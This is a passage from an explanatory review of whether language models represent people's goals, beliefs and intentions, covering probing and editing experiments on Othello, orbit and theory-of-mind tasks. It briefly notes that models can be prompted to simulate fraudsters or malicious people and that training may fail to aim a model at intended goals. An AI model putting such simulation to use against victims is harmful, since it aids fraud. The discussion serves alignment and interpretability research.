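A model could also predict people well using concepts that match ours only on familiar data. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth suggests that his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky is over the natural abstraction hypothesis. He gives a 10% to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right to reject it. If human concepts couldn't be translated faithfully into an AI's concepts, developers couldn't make the AI follow instructions reliably, let alone give it human values.

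In his reply, Yudkowsky says he wouldn't be surprised if an AI had a recognisable concept of an electron, because that concept helps with pure prediction of the natural world. He expects larger differences in concepts that depend on the mind using them, such as "easy to understand", and thinks human values depend heavily on such concepts. He adds that more of the disagreement is probably about whether training can point an AI in any direction its builders intend, even if there is a good translation between its concepts and human ones.

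One commenter answered that predicting people also depends on what goes on inside them. Treating them as agents with goals is an efficient way to predict them, so a good predictor should represent those goals fairly explicitly. This reply is especially strong for language models, because most text has little to do with electrons, while people constantly write about what they find easy, painful or unfair. A model with no equivalent of "easy to understand" would predict textbook reviews badly.

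But predicting reviews well only requires the model's concept to agree with ours wherever the reviews depend on it. As with Mara and Tom, two concepts that lead to the same predictions for every context in the corpus fit the training data equally well. Wentworth acknowledges in the AXRP interview that good performance alone doesn't force a system to have human-like concepts. The system could encrypt its inputs and decrypt its outputs, with what looks like noise in between. He expects the convergence to come from training favouring solutions that still work when the data or the parameters change slightly. His case therefore depends on how training generalises, not only on the need to predict well.

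### Stated goals and real ones

People's descriptions of what they want are often wrong. In the interview, Wentworth jokes that people who name kale salad as their favourite food are probably describing what makes a good impression. A model trained on text might therefore learn what people claim to want rather than what they actually want.

A good predictor often needs to represent both what people say they want and what they actually want. Suppose a customer writes "no rush" and sends an angry message two days later. Predicting the first message requires knowing how people present themselves, and predicting the second requires knowing that she was in a hurry. Another commenter on Wentworth's post thought stated and real preferences differ so much that aligning an AI with someone's values is an incoherent idea. Someone replied that a predictor would need to represent stated values even when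 they don't match behaviour, because people use them to understand themselves, and that understanding affects what they do.

A stated goal is already in the words the model has to predict, but a real goal that differs from it matters for prediction only if it shows up later in text that the corpus includes. If a shop's archive keeps customers' first messages but not their later complaints, a model trained on it can predict "no rush" perfectly without representing the impatience of the customer who wrote it.

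### Representing a goal and pursuing it

None of this makes a model try to give people what they want. The commenter who expected good predictors to represent human values fairly explicitly saw little reason for those representations to become the AI's own values. Researchers who could find the representations might still use them as a starting point for giving an AI better goals. Wentworth also doubts that ordinary training can reliably aim an AI at a goal its builders choose. He puts more hope, in that discussion, in methods that would redirect a trained system towards a concept it already represents.

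Andreas's second claim describes something between the two. When a model continues a customer's complaint, its representation of her goal affects the words it generates, so it writes what she would write to get her refund. When the same model writes the agent's reply, her goal has to affect the agent's words instead. Pretraining makes that connection only as strong as it is in the corpus. In the earlier example where every agent answers from a template, the model could represent her goal while writing her complaint and still produce the template when writing the agent's reply. In experiments, Kwon found a milder gap of this kind in models that represented what people hoped to hear but often replied with criticism anyway.

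Prediction also doesn't favour good goals over bad ones. To continue a fraudulent email convincingly, a model has to track what the fraudster wants from the victim and what the victim fears or hopes for. Andreas warns that people can prompt language models to simulate someone with malicious intentions, and that better methods for conditioning a model on a goal could make this easier.

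## What do sequence predictors keep when the true state of the world is known?

A perfect predictor of text has to distinguish two goals only if they lead to different words in some context that occurs. Nobody knows what every writer in a language model's corpus wanted, so we can't check whether the model makes exactly those distinctions. Researchers can run this check in a small artificial world because they write the rules that generate the sequences. They know the hidden state at every step and can often calculate the best possible prediction. If a model predicts well but has lost part of the state, they can find out which part.

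Experiments in which the true state is known seem to give conflicting results. Some small models keep distinctions that don't affect the very next token, while others predict almost perfectly but show little sign of the physical law or game board behind their data.

### Belief states

Suppose a sequence repeats the same three steps forever: a 0, a 1 and then a random digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point can work out only gradually which step comes next. The reader's probabilities for the possible hidden states at any moment make up a belief state.

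After "01", the reader knows that the random digit comes next, because no other part of the sequence can produce a 0 followed by a 1. After "10", the next step is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Either way, the next digit has a 50% chance of being 0. But the digit after that is always 0 if the reader has seen "01", and has a 25% chance of being 0 if the reader has seen "10". A model that merged the two belief states would predict the next digit just as well, but would predict the one after it much worse unless it could reread the earlier digits.

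Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in small transformers trained on two other processes. One process has three hidden states and three possible tokens, and an ideal reader's belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. They fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in the last layer to the ideal reader's probabilities for the hidden states, and the map reproduced the fractal. It also reproduced the fractal when they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input.

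The other process produces two random digits, followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next digit. A linear map could recover all of them from the layers combined, but not from any single layer. Distances between the ideal reader's belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the model's representations of them, while differences in next-digit probabilities explained only 31%.

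The model had therefore kept distinctions that it didn't need to predict the next digit. The last layer represented them poorly, which doesn't hurt the predictions because that layer only has to produce the next digit's probabilities. A probe that reads only the last layer could miss these distinctions.

Shai and colleagues didn't edit the belief states to see whether the predictions changed. They expect the belief states behind natural language to need more dimensions than a language model has, so a model would have to compress them. They don't establish what the model would drop.

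### Tracking several things separately

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests how a model could save space. The researchers ran five hidden processes side by side and gave each of the 432 combinations of the processes' outputs its own token. Nothing in the data marked which tokens shared any of these outputs.

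Each of the five processes has three hidden states, so tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. If the processes are independent, tracking each one separately takes only two dimensions per process, or 10 in total, and loses no information. Before training, about 100 dimensions covered 95% of the variation in the model's activations. After training, 11 were enough, and the main directions for different processes were nearly perpendicular. Larger models with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results.

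The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones, so that tracking each process separately loses information. A random token gives misleading evidence about all five processes, so an ideal predictor that finds it was misled about one should also doubt what it inferred about the others. The models' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps at every noise level. They later expanded to recover the links between processes when there was a lot of noise, but stayed small when there was little. What a model discards therefore depends on the order in which it learns things, as well as on what an ideal predictor would need.

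### Hidden causes

A goal can affect many of the words in a message, which makes it a common cause of those words. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) uses a minimal version of this situation. Its sequences consist of groups of three tokens in random order. One token, the parent, is positive or negative, and each of the other two, its children, matches it with a fixed probability. If that probability is 80%, one positive child makes a positive parent 80% likely, two positive children make it 94% likely, and two children that disagree leave it at 50%.

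The researchers trained transformers with only 4,051 parameters on three such sets of tokens. For one set, they never trained the models to predict the parent from both children, but the models still did this far better than a random baseline, with about ten times their average error. When the researchers changed the activations that tracked the parent, the predictions shifted as the rules of probability require. The models therefore used their estimate of the hidden cause, and partly generalised the method for combining evidence.

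*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) applies the belief-state test to text closer to ordinary language. The researchers made a text generator's output depend on a hidden variable with eight states. They then took a model trained on that text and fitted a linear map from its activations to the probabilities an ideal reader would assign to each state. The model's activations held a noisier version of those probabilities. A control model not trained on the text tracked them poorly, though it could predict the current state more often than chance.

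### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test for the hidden state without reading activations. They give a trained model a small amount of extra training on a new task whose answers depend only on the state, then examine how it generalises. They call this an inductive bias probe, after a learner's tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others. If what the model has learned is organised around the true state, it should generalise from the new examples according to that state.

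A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the positions of planets at regular intervals from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. In Newton's mechanics, the next position follows from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. But after extra training on functions of these quantities, the model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

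They also trained the model to predict gravitational force and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its outputs. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered the correct law every time from the outputs of a simple predictor that had access to the true state.

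That predictor had an unfair advantage because no model could work out a planet's mass from its positions in the main simulation, where mass has almost no effect on the planet's path. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two force values from each test orbit in the extra training. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion does reveal both masses. The search still found a wrong formula, so missing information can't explain the whole failure.

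Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the original model's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours, and a linear map from its token representations explained only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. Liu and colleagues trained new models on continuous coordinates in a simpler simulation, adding noise to the past positions to make long predictions more stable.

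The amount of history available to these models then affected what linear probes could read:

| Past positions the model can use | Force | Shape and orientation of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | R² about 0.999 | R² about 0.9 |
| 100 | R² about 0.9 | R² about 0.998 |

R² is the share of variation that a probe explains. A model needs only two positions to calculate the next one from the force. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, and continue along it. The models with more history also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

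In this simulation the sun's mass is fixed, so a planet's position determines the force on it. A model that represents the orbit and the planet's place on it has all the information needed to calculate the force, even if a linear probe can't recover the force precisely. The long-history models may therefore have kept most of the information about the force, but in a form that is harder to extract. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the inductive bias probe, so we don't know whether their short-history models would have passed it.

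### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also tested two worlds with a finite number of states. In one, a token moves left, moves right or stays still on a line of five positions. The other is Othello, a board game in which players place tokens and flip their opponent's tokens by enclosing them. The models received only lists of moves. The next move that a transformer rated most likely was legal every time on the line and 99.9% of the time in Othello.

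For each test, they gave every state a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and calculated two scores. One measures whether the model gives the same answer for different sequences that lead to the same state, such as "right, left" and "stay, stay" on the line, which both end where they began. The other measures whether the model can give different answers for different states. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

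| Transformer | Same answer for the same state | Different answers for different states |
|---|---|---|
| Line, not pretrained | 0.268 | 0.742 |
| Line, pretrained on moves | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| Othello, not pretrained | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Othello, pretrained on moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Pretraining on Othello left the first score almost unchanged and lowered the second. To see which states the model confused, Vafa and colleagues grouped boards by their legal next moves, a division they call the next-token partition. The Othello transformer scored 0.458 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 at distinguishing boards with different ones. The gap also appeared on the line and in all four other types of network they tested. A model trained to output the whole board often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

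The model can't have lost the distinctions completely. The three middle positions on the line allow the same moves, but a model that couldn't tell them apart would soon predict an illegal move near an end. Pretraining also helped with some new tasks that depend on the Othello board. After training to judge which colour had more tokens, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. The two Othello scores also come from a narrow test, which used only openings of up to ten moves, with the same moves in different orders.

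### How training preserves what the next token doesn't need

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why a model might represent such distinctions, but less reliably. Training can strengthen a feature at a given position in three ways:

- The feature helps predict the next token.
- Later positions read the feature through attention and use it for their own predictions, which the researchers call pre-caching.
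- The feature is useful at other positions, and the same weights run at every position, so the model computes it here as well.

Researchers retrained an Othello transformer while measuring three contributions to its representation of the board. For squares that didn't affect the next legal moves, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two were positive. Linear probes could still read these squares, though less accurately than squares that did affect the next legal moves, and this gap in accuracy widened in deeper layers.

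Pre-caching also matters for ordinary language. Rofin and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and blocked the part of the training signal that rewards a position for helping later ones. The loss rose by 30%, but probes for grammar worked about as well as before. So the models needed to prepare some information for later use, but not simple grammar. The researchers didn't probe for the characters' goals.

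A model can also fail to merge situations that it should treat alike. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to find routes through networks of 100 points. Two partial routes with the same destination and next position should have the same continuation. Yet in random networks, the models' last-layer representations of such routes had an average similarity of only 0.29. Representations that point in the same direction would score 1, and random pairs scored 0.01.

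Training the model to predict four tokens at once raised the similarity to 0.44, but this kind of training can also teach illegal shortcuts. In a simple example, the routes were A–C–E and B–D–E. Because C and D both lead to E, predicting two steps ahead strengthened a link from A to D that never occurred in the data.

### Readable boards that can't be edited

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained the same transformer design, with 25 million parameters, on four versions of Othello and several versions of Rayworld, in which two discs drift across a flat space. The Rayworld model receives each moment as a row of pixels, one for each ray sent out from an observer, and has to predict the next row. It never receives the discs' positions.

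Brodjian and colleagues tested whether they could edit the state inside the model. They changed a token's colour or moved a disc in the true simulator, made a matching change to the model's activations, and compared the model's next prediction with the simulator's. Their edit score runs from −1, if the prediction still fits the original state, to +1, if it fits the edited one. They count an edit as a success if it scores at least +0.4 and also improves the whole prediction enough.

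One method moves the activations along the directions that a linear probe uses to read the state. Another trains a small network, called an inverse map, to produce activations from a description of the state, then overwrites one layer with the network's output.

| World | Linear probe's score (1 is perfect) | Edit along the probe's directions | Edit with the inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
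| Simpler placement rule, with flipping | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Simpler placement rule, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement rule, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld with 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10 | +0.59 |

In the fourth version of Othello, the probe recovered every board perfectly, but no edit changed the model's predictions to match. Without flipping, the standard placement rule gives each square the same colour in every game, forming a checkerboard pattern. A probe can therefore work out all the colours from which squares are occupied, and it was just as accurate on an untrained model. The training data had no examples of a token with the other colour, so training put no pressure on the model to represent colour separately from position.

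The third version is less clear-cut because colour still affects which moves are legal. But a token keeps the colour of the player who placed it, so the model can work out colours from the list of moves. Single-token edits worked (+0.86) when the researchers fitted the inverse map to one step of the game, but the same map failed at steps where the other player was about to move. The model seems to use colour in this version, but in a form that changes during the game.

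In standard Othello, flipping makes a piece's colour depend on many earlier moves. The model appears to combine those moves into a representation of the board in its middle layers and predict from it, since edits to those layers worked best. In Rayworld, moving the activations along the probe's directions made the probe's output match the new position exactly, but the disc hardly moved in the predicted frame. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that the Rayworld model shifts and refines its recent images without computing where the discs are. If so, the inverse map would succeed by writing part of the next image.

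### Many viewpoints and rereading

If a model only has to predict what is visible from one viewpoint, it can ignore differences between states that look the same from that viewpoint. Brodjian and colleagues therefore made a version of Rayworld in which each frame came from a different viewpoint. The model had to process the current frame before it learned the next viewpoint. In one design, it then had to predict the next frame using only the activations from processing the current one, so those activations had to contain the information needed for any viewpoint that might come next.

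With eight rays, the score for edits along the linear probe's directions rose from +0.21 to +0.55, which counts as a success. With 128 rays, it rose from −0.02 to only +0.20. When the eight-ray model could look back at the whole history after receiving the viewpoint, the score fell to −0.79. The model could then use the earlier frames to predict the view from that particular viewpoint, so it didn't need a summary that would work for every viewpoint.

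Rereading earlier frames can also undo an edit. In standard Rayworld, an inverse-map edit moved a disc in the next predicted frame, scoring +0.61 on 32 test cases. One step later, the score was −0.63 because the model had reread the original frames, which outweighed the single frame that showed the disc in its new place. The edit lasted only when the researchers also rewrote the earlier frames to match.

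### Why the results differ

Differences in what later tokens depend on explain much of the disagreement. In the two-digit process, distinctions that don't affect the next digit affect a later one, so discarding them would raise the loss. In the checkerboard version of Othello, position determines colour, so a perfect predictor doesn't need to represent colour separately. The orbit models and Rayworld are harder to classify, because several descriptions of the same history allow equally good predictions, and the one researchers look for may not be the one the model uses.

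The results also depend on the test. In standard Othello, probes can read the board from a model's internal representation, and editing that representation changes the predictions. Yet pretraining didn't help Vafa and colleagues' transformer generalise according to the board when it learned a new task from 100 examples. A model can use the board to choose legal moves without relying on it to learn something new. Fitting a probe to a million examples, changing one prediction and teaching a new task with 100 examples therefore test different things about the same information.

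### What carries over to goals in text

None of these experiments tested what people want, so applying them to human goals is an inference.

A customer's message is a little like a Rayworld frame before the model receives the next viewpoint. The following text could be a reply, an internal note or an angry second email, and her wish may affect each of them differently. This should encourage a model to represent the wish in a form that works for all of them. But most language models can reread the message, which makes such a representation less necessary. A model might work out what she wants only when it writes the reply, so a probe could fail on the message and succeed later. The effect of an edit made while the model reads her message could also fade as it rereads her actual words. Models that merge old entries, such as DeepSeek-V4, may benefit more from summarising her wish early, though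 nobody has tested this.

The checkerboard result also suggests that a probe can seem to find a goal that the model doesn't separately represent. Suppose that in some corpus, all the customers who mention a deadline want the shop to act, and no other customers do. A probe could identify these customers perfectly by detecting the deadline, even if the model had no separate representation of what they want. The model might then misread a customer who mentions a deadline only to explain why she no longer needs the parcel.

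According to *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), next-token training on chess games between strong players can't teach a model to tell illegal moves from bad ones, because strong players avoid both. Similarly, training on the replies of Mara and Tom, the help-desk agents, can't teach a model to tell their goals apart, because their replies never differ.

Many messages also fit more than one goal. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a comparable case, in which one transformer learns several versions of Othello and the same moves can lead to different boards. The best prediction then combines the legal moves from each possible board, weighted by how likely each version is. Editing the model's representation of the board along directions found for one version changed predictions for another version about as well as that version's own directions did. If language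 models handle goals in a similar way, a direction that seems to represent one goal may also affect what the model writes for people with a different goal.

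## How well do language models represent other people's beliefs and intentions?

Researchers can check a model of Othello against the true board. Stories allow a similar check on a model of a character's mind, because the author decides what each character has seen. Psychologists call the ability to work out other people's mental states theory of mind, and they usually test it with a false-belief task. In the classic version, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves it to a box, and Sally comes back. To predict where Sally will look, a reader has to distinguish where she believes the marble is from where it actually is.

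Most studies of how language models represent other people's minds test only false beliefs, like Sally's in the Sally-Anne test, and far fewer test desires or intentions. A customer who wrongly believes that her parcel is lost may ask for a refund even though she would rather have the parcel. A model could represent her false belief without representing what she wants, so evidence about beliefs is only indirect evidence about goals.

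### Reading a character's belief

Much of this work builds on *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, a 2024 paper that trained linear probes on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. Many heads mainly represented what an all-knowing reader would believe, but a distinct group also represented what a character believed. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed the model's answers.

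Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, found similar attention heads in two models that take video as well as text. In their videos, figures move between rooms and can't see what happens behind a closed door. From the middle layers onwards, some heads separated what a figure could know from what the viewer knew. Adjusting those heads improved the models' answers.

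The all-knowing view also seems to form in earlier layers of a model than the character's view. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports that Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) found the all-knowing view in the earliest layers, while characters' beliefs emerged at intermediate depth. Sally's belief may need more layers because the model has to work out what she saw as well as what happened to the marble.

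Steele and colleagues examined how models keep a person's belief separate from reality. They used sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." By copying small parts of the activations from one prompt to another, they found some directions that hold a colour and others that select whether the answer comes from Anna's belief or from reality. Editing the colour directions changed answers about reality nearly as much as answers about belief. A probe that detects "blue" in those directions therefore doesn't show whether blue is the colour Anna believes the cup to be.

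Steele and colleagues found that models represented the colour along largely the same directions whether the text stated Anna's belief or the model had to infer it from what she had seen. These models had only been pretrained, so this doesn't require post-training. In the five model families they tested, the ability to infer a belief from what someone had seen appeared between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

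### Stories, photographs and code

In people, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Many researchers take this as a sign of machinery dedicated to other minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked for anything comparable in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a post-trained open model, and repeated some of the tests in Gemma-2-27B. They used three tasks:

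- **Belief.** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
- **Photograph.** Someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show it?
- **Code.** A Python program copies a list with `b = a.copy()` and then changes `a`. What does `b` contain?

In all three tasks, the answer is the old value. Each task also has a version in which the record is up to date because Alice watches the move, the photographer arrives after the move, or the program uses `b = a`, which makes both names refer to the same list.

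Sahin and colleagues ran the model on pairs of prompts. For each of its 1,920 attention heads, they took the head's output at the last token of one prompt, put it in the same place in the other prompt, and measured how far the scores for the possible answers shifted.

The paired stories make it possible to tell whether a head signals that a belief is out of date or carries the answer itself. Suppose that in one story Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, and in the other she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. The right answer is Elm Avenue both times. If a head signals only that Alice's belief is out of date, copying its output from the first story into the second should push the model towards the truck's old location in the second story, Juniper Lane. A head that carried only the words "Elm Avenue" couldn't produce that shift, because Elm Avenue is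 already the right answer in both stories.

The heads that tracked outdated beliefs were mostly in layers 29 to 35. Pairs that changed the answer but not whether the belief was out of date identified mostly different heads, in layers 36 to 46. When both changed at once, the effects across all heads had a correlation of 0.98 with the sum of the two separate patterns (0.99 in Gemma).

Sahin and colleagues then compared the patterns between tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same heads had proportionally the same effects.

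| Tasks compared | Effects when the record's status changes | Effects when the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Belief and code | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photograph and code | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Similar patterns could still reflect different signals, so the researchers also tested whether the signal from one task could change the model's answers on another. They chose 22 attention heads that tracked outdated beliefs and, for each task, calculated the average difference in the heads' outputs between outdated and current records. They then added these differences to the heads' outputs while the model answered questions. The table shows how far each task's difference shifted the model towards the other answer, as a percentage of the shift produced by the tested task's own difference.

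| Questions about | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

On belief questions, the direction from photographs worked slightly better than the direction from beliefs. Assigning the same directions to the wrong heads had almost no effect. Transfer to photographs and code was weaker, perhaps partly because the researchers had selected the heads for their effect on beliefs.

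The signal appears to direct the attention of later heads. When the researchers removed it from stories with a false belief, the heads that retrieve the answer attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one. Adding it to stories with a true belief had the opposite effect. But with only two locations, it is hard to tell whether the signal points to the old location or is simply a bias towards one of two options.

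### Why one mechanism could serve all three tasks

If training favors compact compression, we would expect a model to use the same mechanism for outdated beliefs and other outdated records. Suppose a character's outdated belief determines one token in 10,000, and outdated photographs, maps, meeting minutes and copied variables together determine nine more. A mechanism for beliefs alone would help predict only the first of these, whereas a general mechanism for records that no longer match the world would help predict all ten and might need little more storage.

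Once a model has the general mechanism, a separate one for false beliefs adds less predictive value, because it can only reduce the prediction loss that remains. Training also applies the same weights at every position, so whatever a model learns from code is available when it processes a story. That alone could lead the model to use one mechanism for both, even if it had capacity for two. The result is therefore consistent with the compression account but isn't specific evidence for it. Sahin and colleagues also didn't test whether the mechanism forms during pretraining or later.

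Belief-specific processing still has some predictive value. A photograph stays the same after it is taken, but Alice might hear from a friend that the truck was moved, guess that Bob moves it on Fridays, or pretend not to know. Predicting her words in those cases requires processing that photographs don't. The three tasks leave out such cases, since each involves one change and one record.

The model must also determine that the record is out of date before any head can signal it. In the belief story, this depends on whether Alice could see the truck, and in the program it depends on whether the code makes a copy. The interventions at the last token could miss the earlier steps that distinguish these situations, and some of those steps could be specific to people. The researchers note that finding no belief-specific heads doesn't prove that none exist.

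### When false-belief performance appears

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tracked how language models' performance on false-belief tests changed during pretraining. They used 192 short passages. In one, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he watches. The passage stops just before naming a location, and the researchers compared the model's probabilities for "garage" and "fridge", so guessing would score 50%.

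The models needed both size and training data to do better than chance. Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens, stayed around chance even with 12 billion parameters. OLMo 2 1B was trained on 4 trillion tokens and didn't improve either. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and only late in pretraining.

For the 7-billion-parameter version, this improvement probably overlaps with the period when Conklin and colleagues' estimate of input information was falling. If so, a model can get better at using information about someone's beliefs while its activations hold less information about the text overall, at least by that coarse measure.

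The success was fragile. The 13-billion model's average accuracy over pretraining depended heavily on the last few words:

| | "David thinks the wine is in the" | "David goes to get the wine from the" |
|---|---|---|
| David missed the move | 67.5% | 29.5% |
| David watched the move | 50.3% | 78.1% |

When the prompt used "goes to get", the model mostly chose the wine's real location, whether or not David knew it. By the end of pretraining, it did slightly better than chance when David had missed the move, and post-training improved this further. When the prompt used "thinks", the model tended to attribute a false belief to David even when he had watched Marta move the wine, and post-training didn't remove this tendency.

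The effect of "thinks" may be useful for predicting text. Writers seldom say that someone thinks the wine is in the fridge when everyone in the story knows it is there. They often use the word to hint that the person is wrong or unsure, so a model trained on ordinary text could learn to treat it as a clue.

The model's confusion about who knew what is harder to explain. Marta moved the wine out of the garage herself, yet after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the 13-billion model favoured the garage. It was more likely to make this error when David had missed the move, as if Marta had missed it too. The model could usually say where the wine was at the start and end, and it learned to do this before it did well on beliefs. But when asked who had first put the wine in the garage, it tended to name Marta. In an email thread between a customer, a courier and a shop, similar confusion could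 lead a model to assume that the customer already knew about a delay that only the courier had reported.

### Desires and intentions

Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, tested beliefs, desires and intentions separately in Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Some of their dialogues are negotiations over food, water and firewood, and others are attempts at persuasion. The researchers ran a model on a dialogue, copied its activations from one layer into a second copy of the model, and asked that copy what each speaker believed, wanted or intended. These are the best results from any layer of Llama-3:

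| Speaker | Belief | Desire | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First negotiator | 25% | 41% | 15% |
| Second negotiator | 28% | 37% | 16% |
| Persuader | 61% | 53% | 43% |
| Person being persuaded | 58% | 72% | 88% |

They conclude that intentions are the hardest of the three to decode. That holds for the negotiators and the persuader, but for the person being persuaded, intentions were the easiest. The questions probably also differ in how many possible answers they have and how often the most common answer occurs, so the columns aren't directly comparable.

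Their other conclusion, that early layers hold most of the information about mental states, is doubtful. Activations from layer 0 gave close to the best results, but they contain little more than the words of the dialogue, so the second copy may have inferred the mental states itself. In the negotiations, accuracy fell below 9% at layer 24 of Llama-3. The information may have been lost by then, or it may have been in a form the second copy couldn't decode.

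After the researchers trained the early layers on correct answers, accuracy for the first negotiator's desires at layer 24 rose from 2% to 51%. This shows that deep layers can carry such information, but not that pretraining put it there. The same training improved the model's own negotiating. Human judges' ratings of how well its replies took the other person's mental state into account rose from 0.17 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the paper's example of the original problem, a model correctly infers that its partner wants firewood, then offers water.

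Question-and-answer tests give a different ranking of which mental states models handle best. *Jev-ToM* (2026) reports separate scores for questions about beliefs and for questions about goals, desires and intentions. Of the 11 models with both scores, most of them small, 10 did better on the second set. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, scored 76% on that set and 64% on beliefs. But the two sets of questions come from different sources and may not be equally hard. The older GPT-3.5 also beat GPT-5.6 Luna on beliefs, which suggests that the scores partly reflect how well a model handles the test format.

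### What users want but don't say

A help desk model deals with real people rather than characters in a story, and nobody tells it what they want. Kwon's experiments on people who share something they made come closest to this situation. In the versions described earlier, the sender's opening remark revealed what they hoped for. In a harder version, the model had to infer this from the circumstances. For example, "it's a birthday present for my mom" suggests that the sender wants appreciation, while "it's going in my portfolio" suggests that they want criticism.

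Probes identified the unstated wish with 87% to 95% accuracy in six models, compared with 65% for a classifier that only counted words. Kwon also trained probes on warmly worded messages and tested them on neutral ones, because birthday presents are a warmer subject than portfolios. Accuracy was 83% in a Qwen model but 63% in a Llama model, so part of the original result may have depended on tone.

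Another experiment used messages in which people described a difficulty and wanted either sympathy or a solution. Probes identified which they wanted with 71% to 86% accuracy, compared with 57% for word counts. Here, adding the probe's direction to the activations changed the replies no more reliably than adding random directions, so there is no good evidence that the models used that direction. The 99% accuracy mentioned earlier for pretrained models was for openly stated wishes. It remains untested whether pretraining alone is enough for models to represent unstated ones. All the messages were artificial.

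*Structured but Silent* (2026) uses stronger text-only baselines to test a related question, whether probes can identify the abilities a request calls for, such as changing something in the outside world. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on two models with 8 billion parameters each got every part of the answer right 60% and 62% of the time. Classifiers that used words, short phrases or a general-purpose summary of the sentence reached only 36% to 39%. What a request requires is different from why someone made it, but a reader who relied only on the wording would get both wrong in similar cases.

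Sometimes the text doesn't determine what the user wants, and then even the best probe can't help. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) describe someone who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. She expects it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month, but it pays at once from her current account and triggers overdraft fees. The researchers built 500 planning problems with hidden goals of this kind. They gave models the plan a simulated user had in mind and some of that user's goals, then asked for the full list of goals.

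The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, found between 44% and 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of problem, and gave exactly the right set in 15% to 56% of cases. A plan usually has side effects that the user doesn't care about, so it is often impossible to tell from the plan alone which results are goals. None of the models asked a question unless told to, though the prompt had asked them for an answer. Instructing them to ask questions greatly improved performance on some types of problem.

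All these purposes are harmless, and the results needn't carry over to people who hide a harmful one.

### Recent models on harder tests

The low scores that writers often quote come from older models. On stories that Sclar and colleagues (2025) generated and selected to be difficult, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was never right. These scores also understate how well the models do on typical stories, because the test stories were chosen for making models fail.

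In September 2026, *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) evaluated newer models on 1,800 questions from a hard test of higher-order beliefs, such as what one person thinks another believes. In these runs, the models wrote out their reasoning but didn't use extended thinking.

| Model | Written reasoning | With the researchers' HOPTRACE method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 59% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 70% |
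| Gemini 3 Flash | 58% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46% | 72% |

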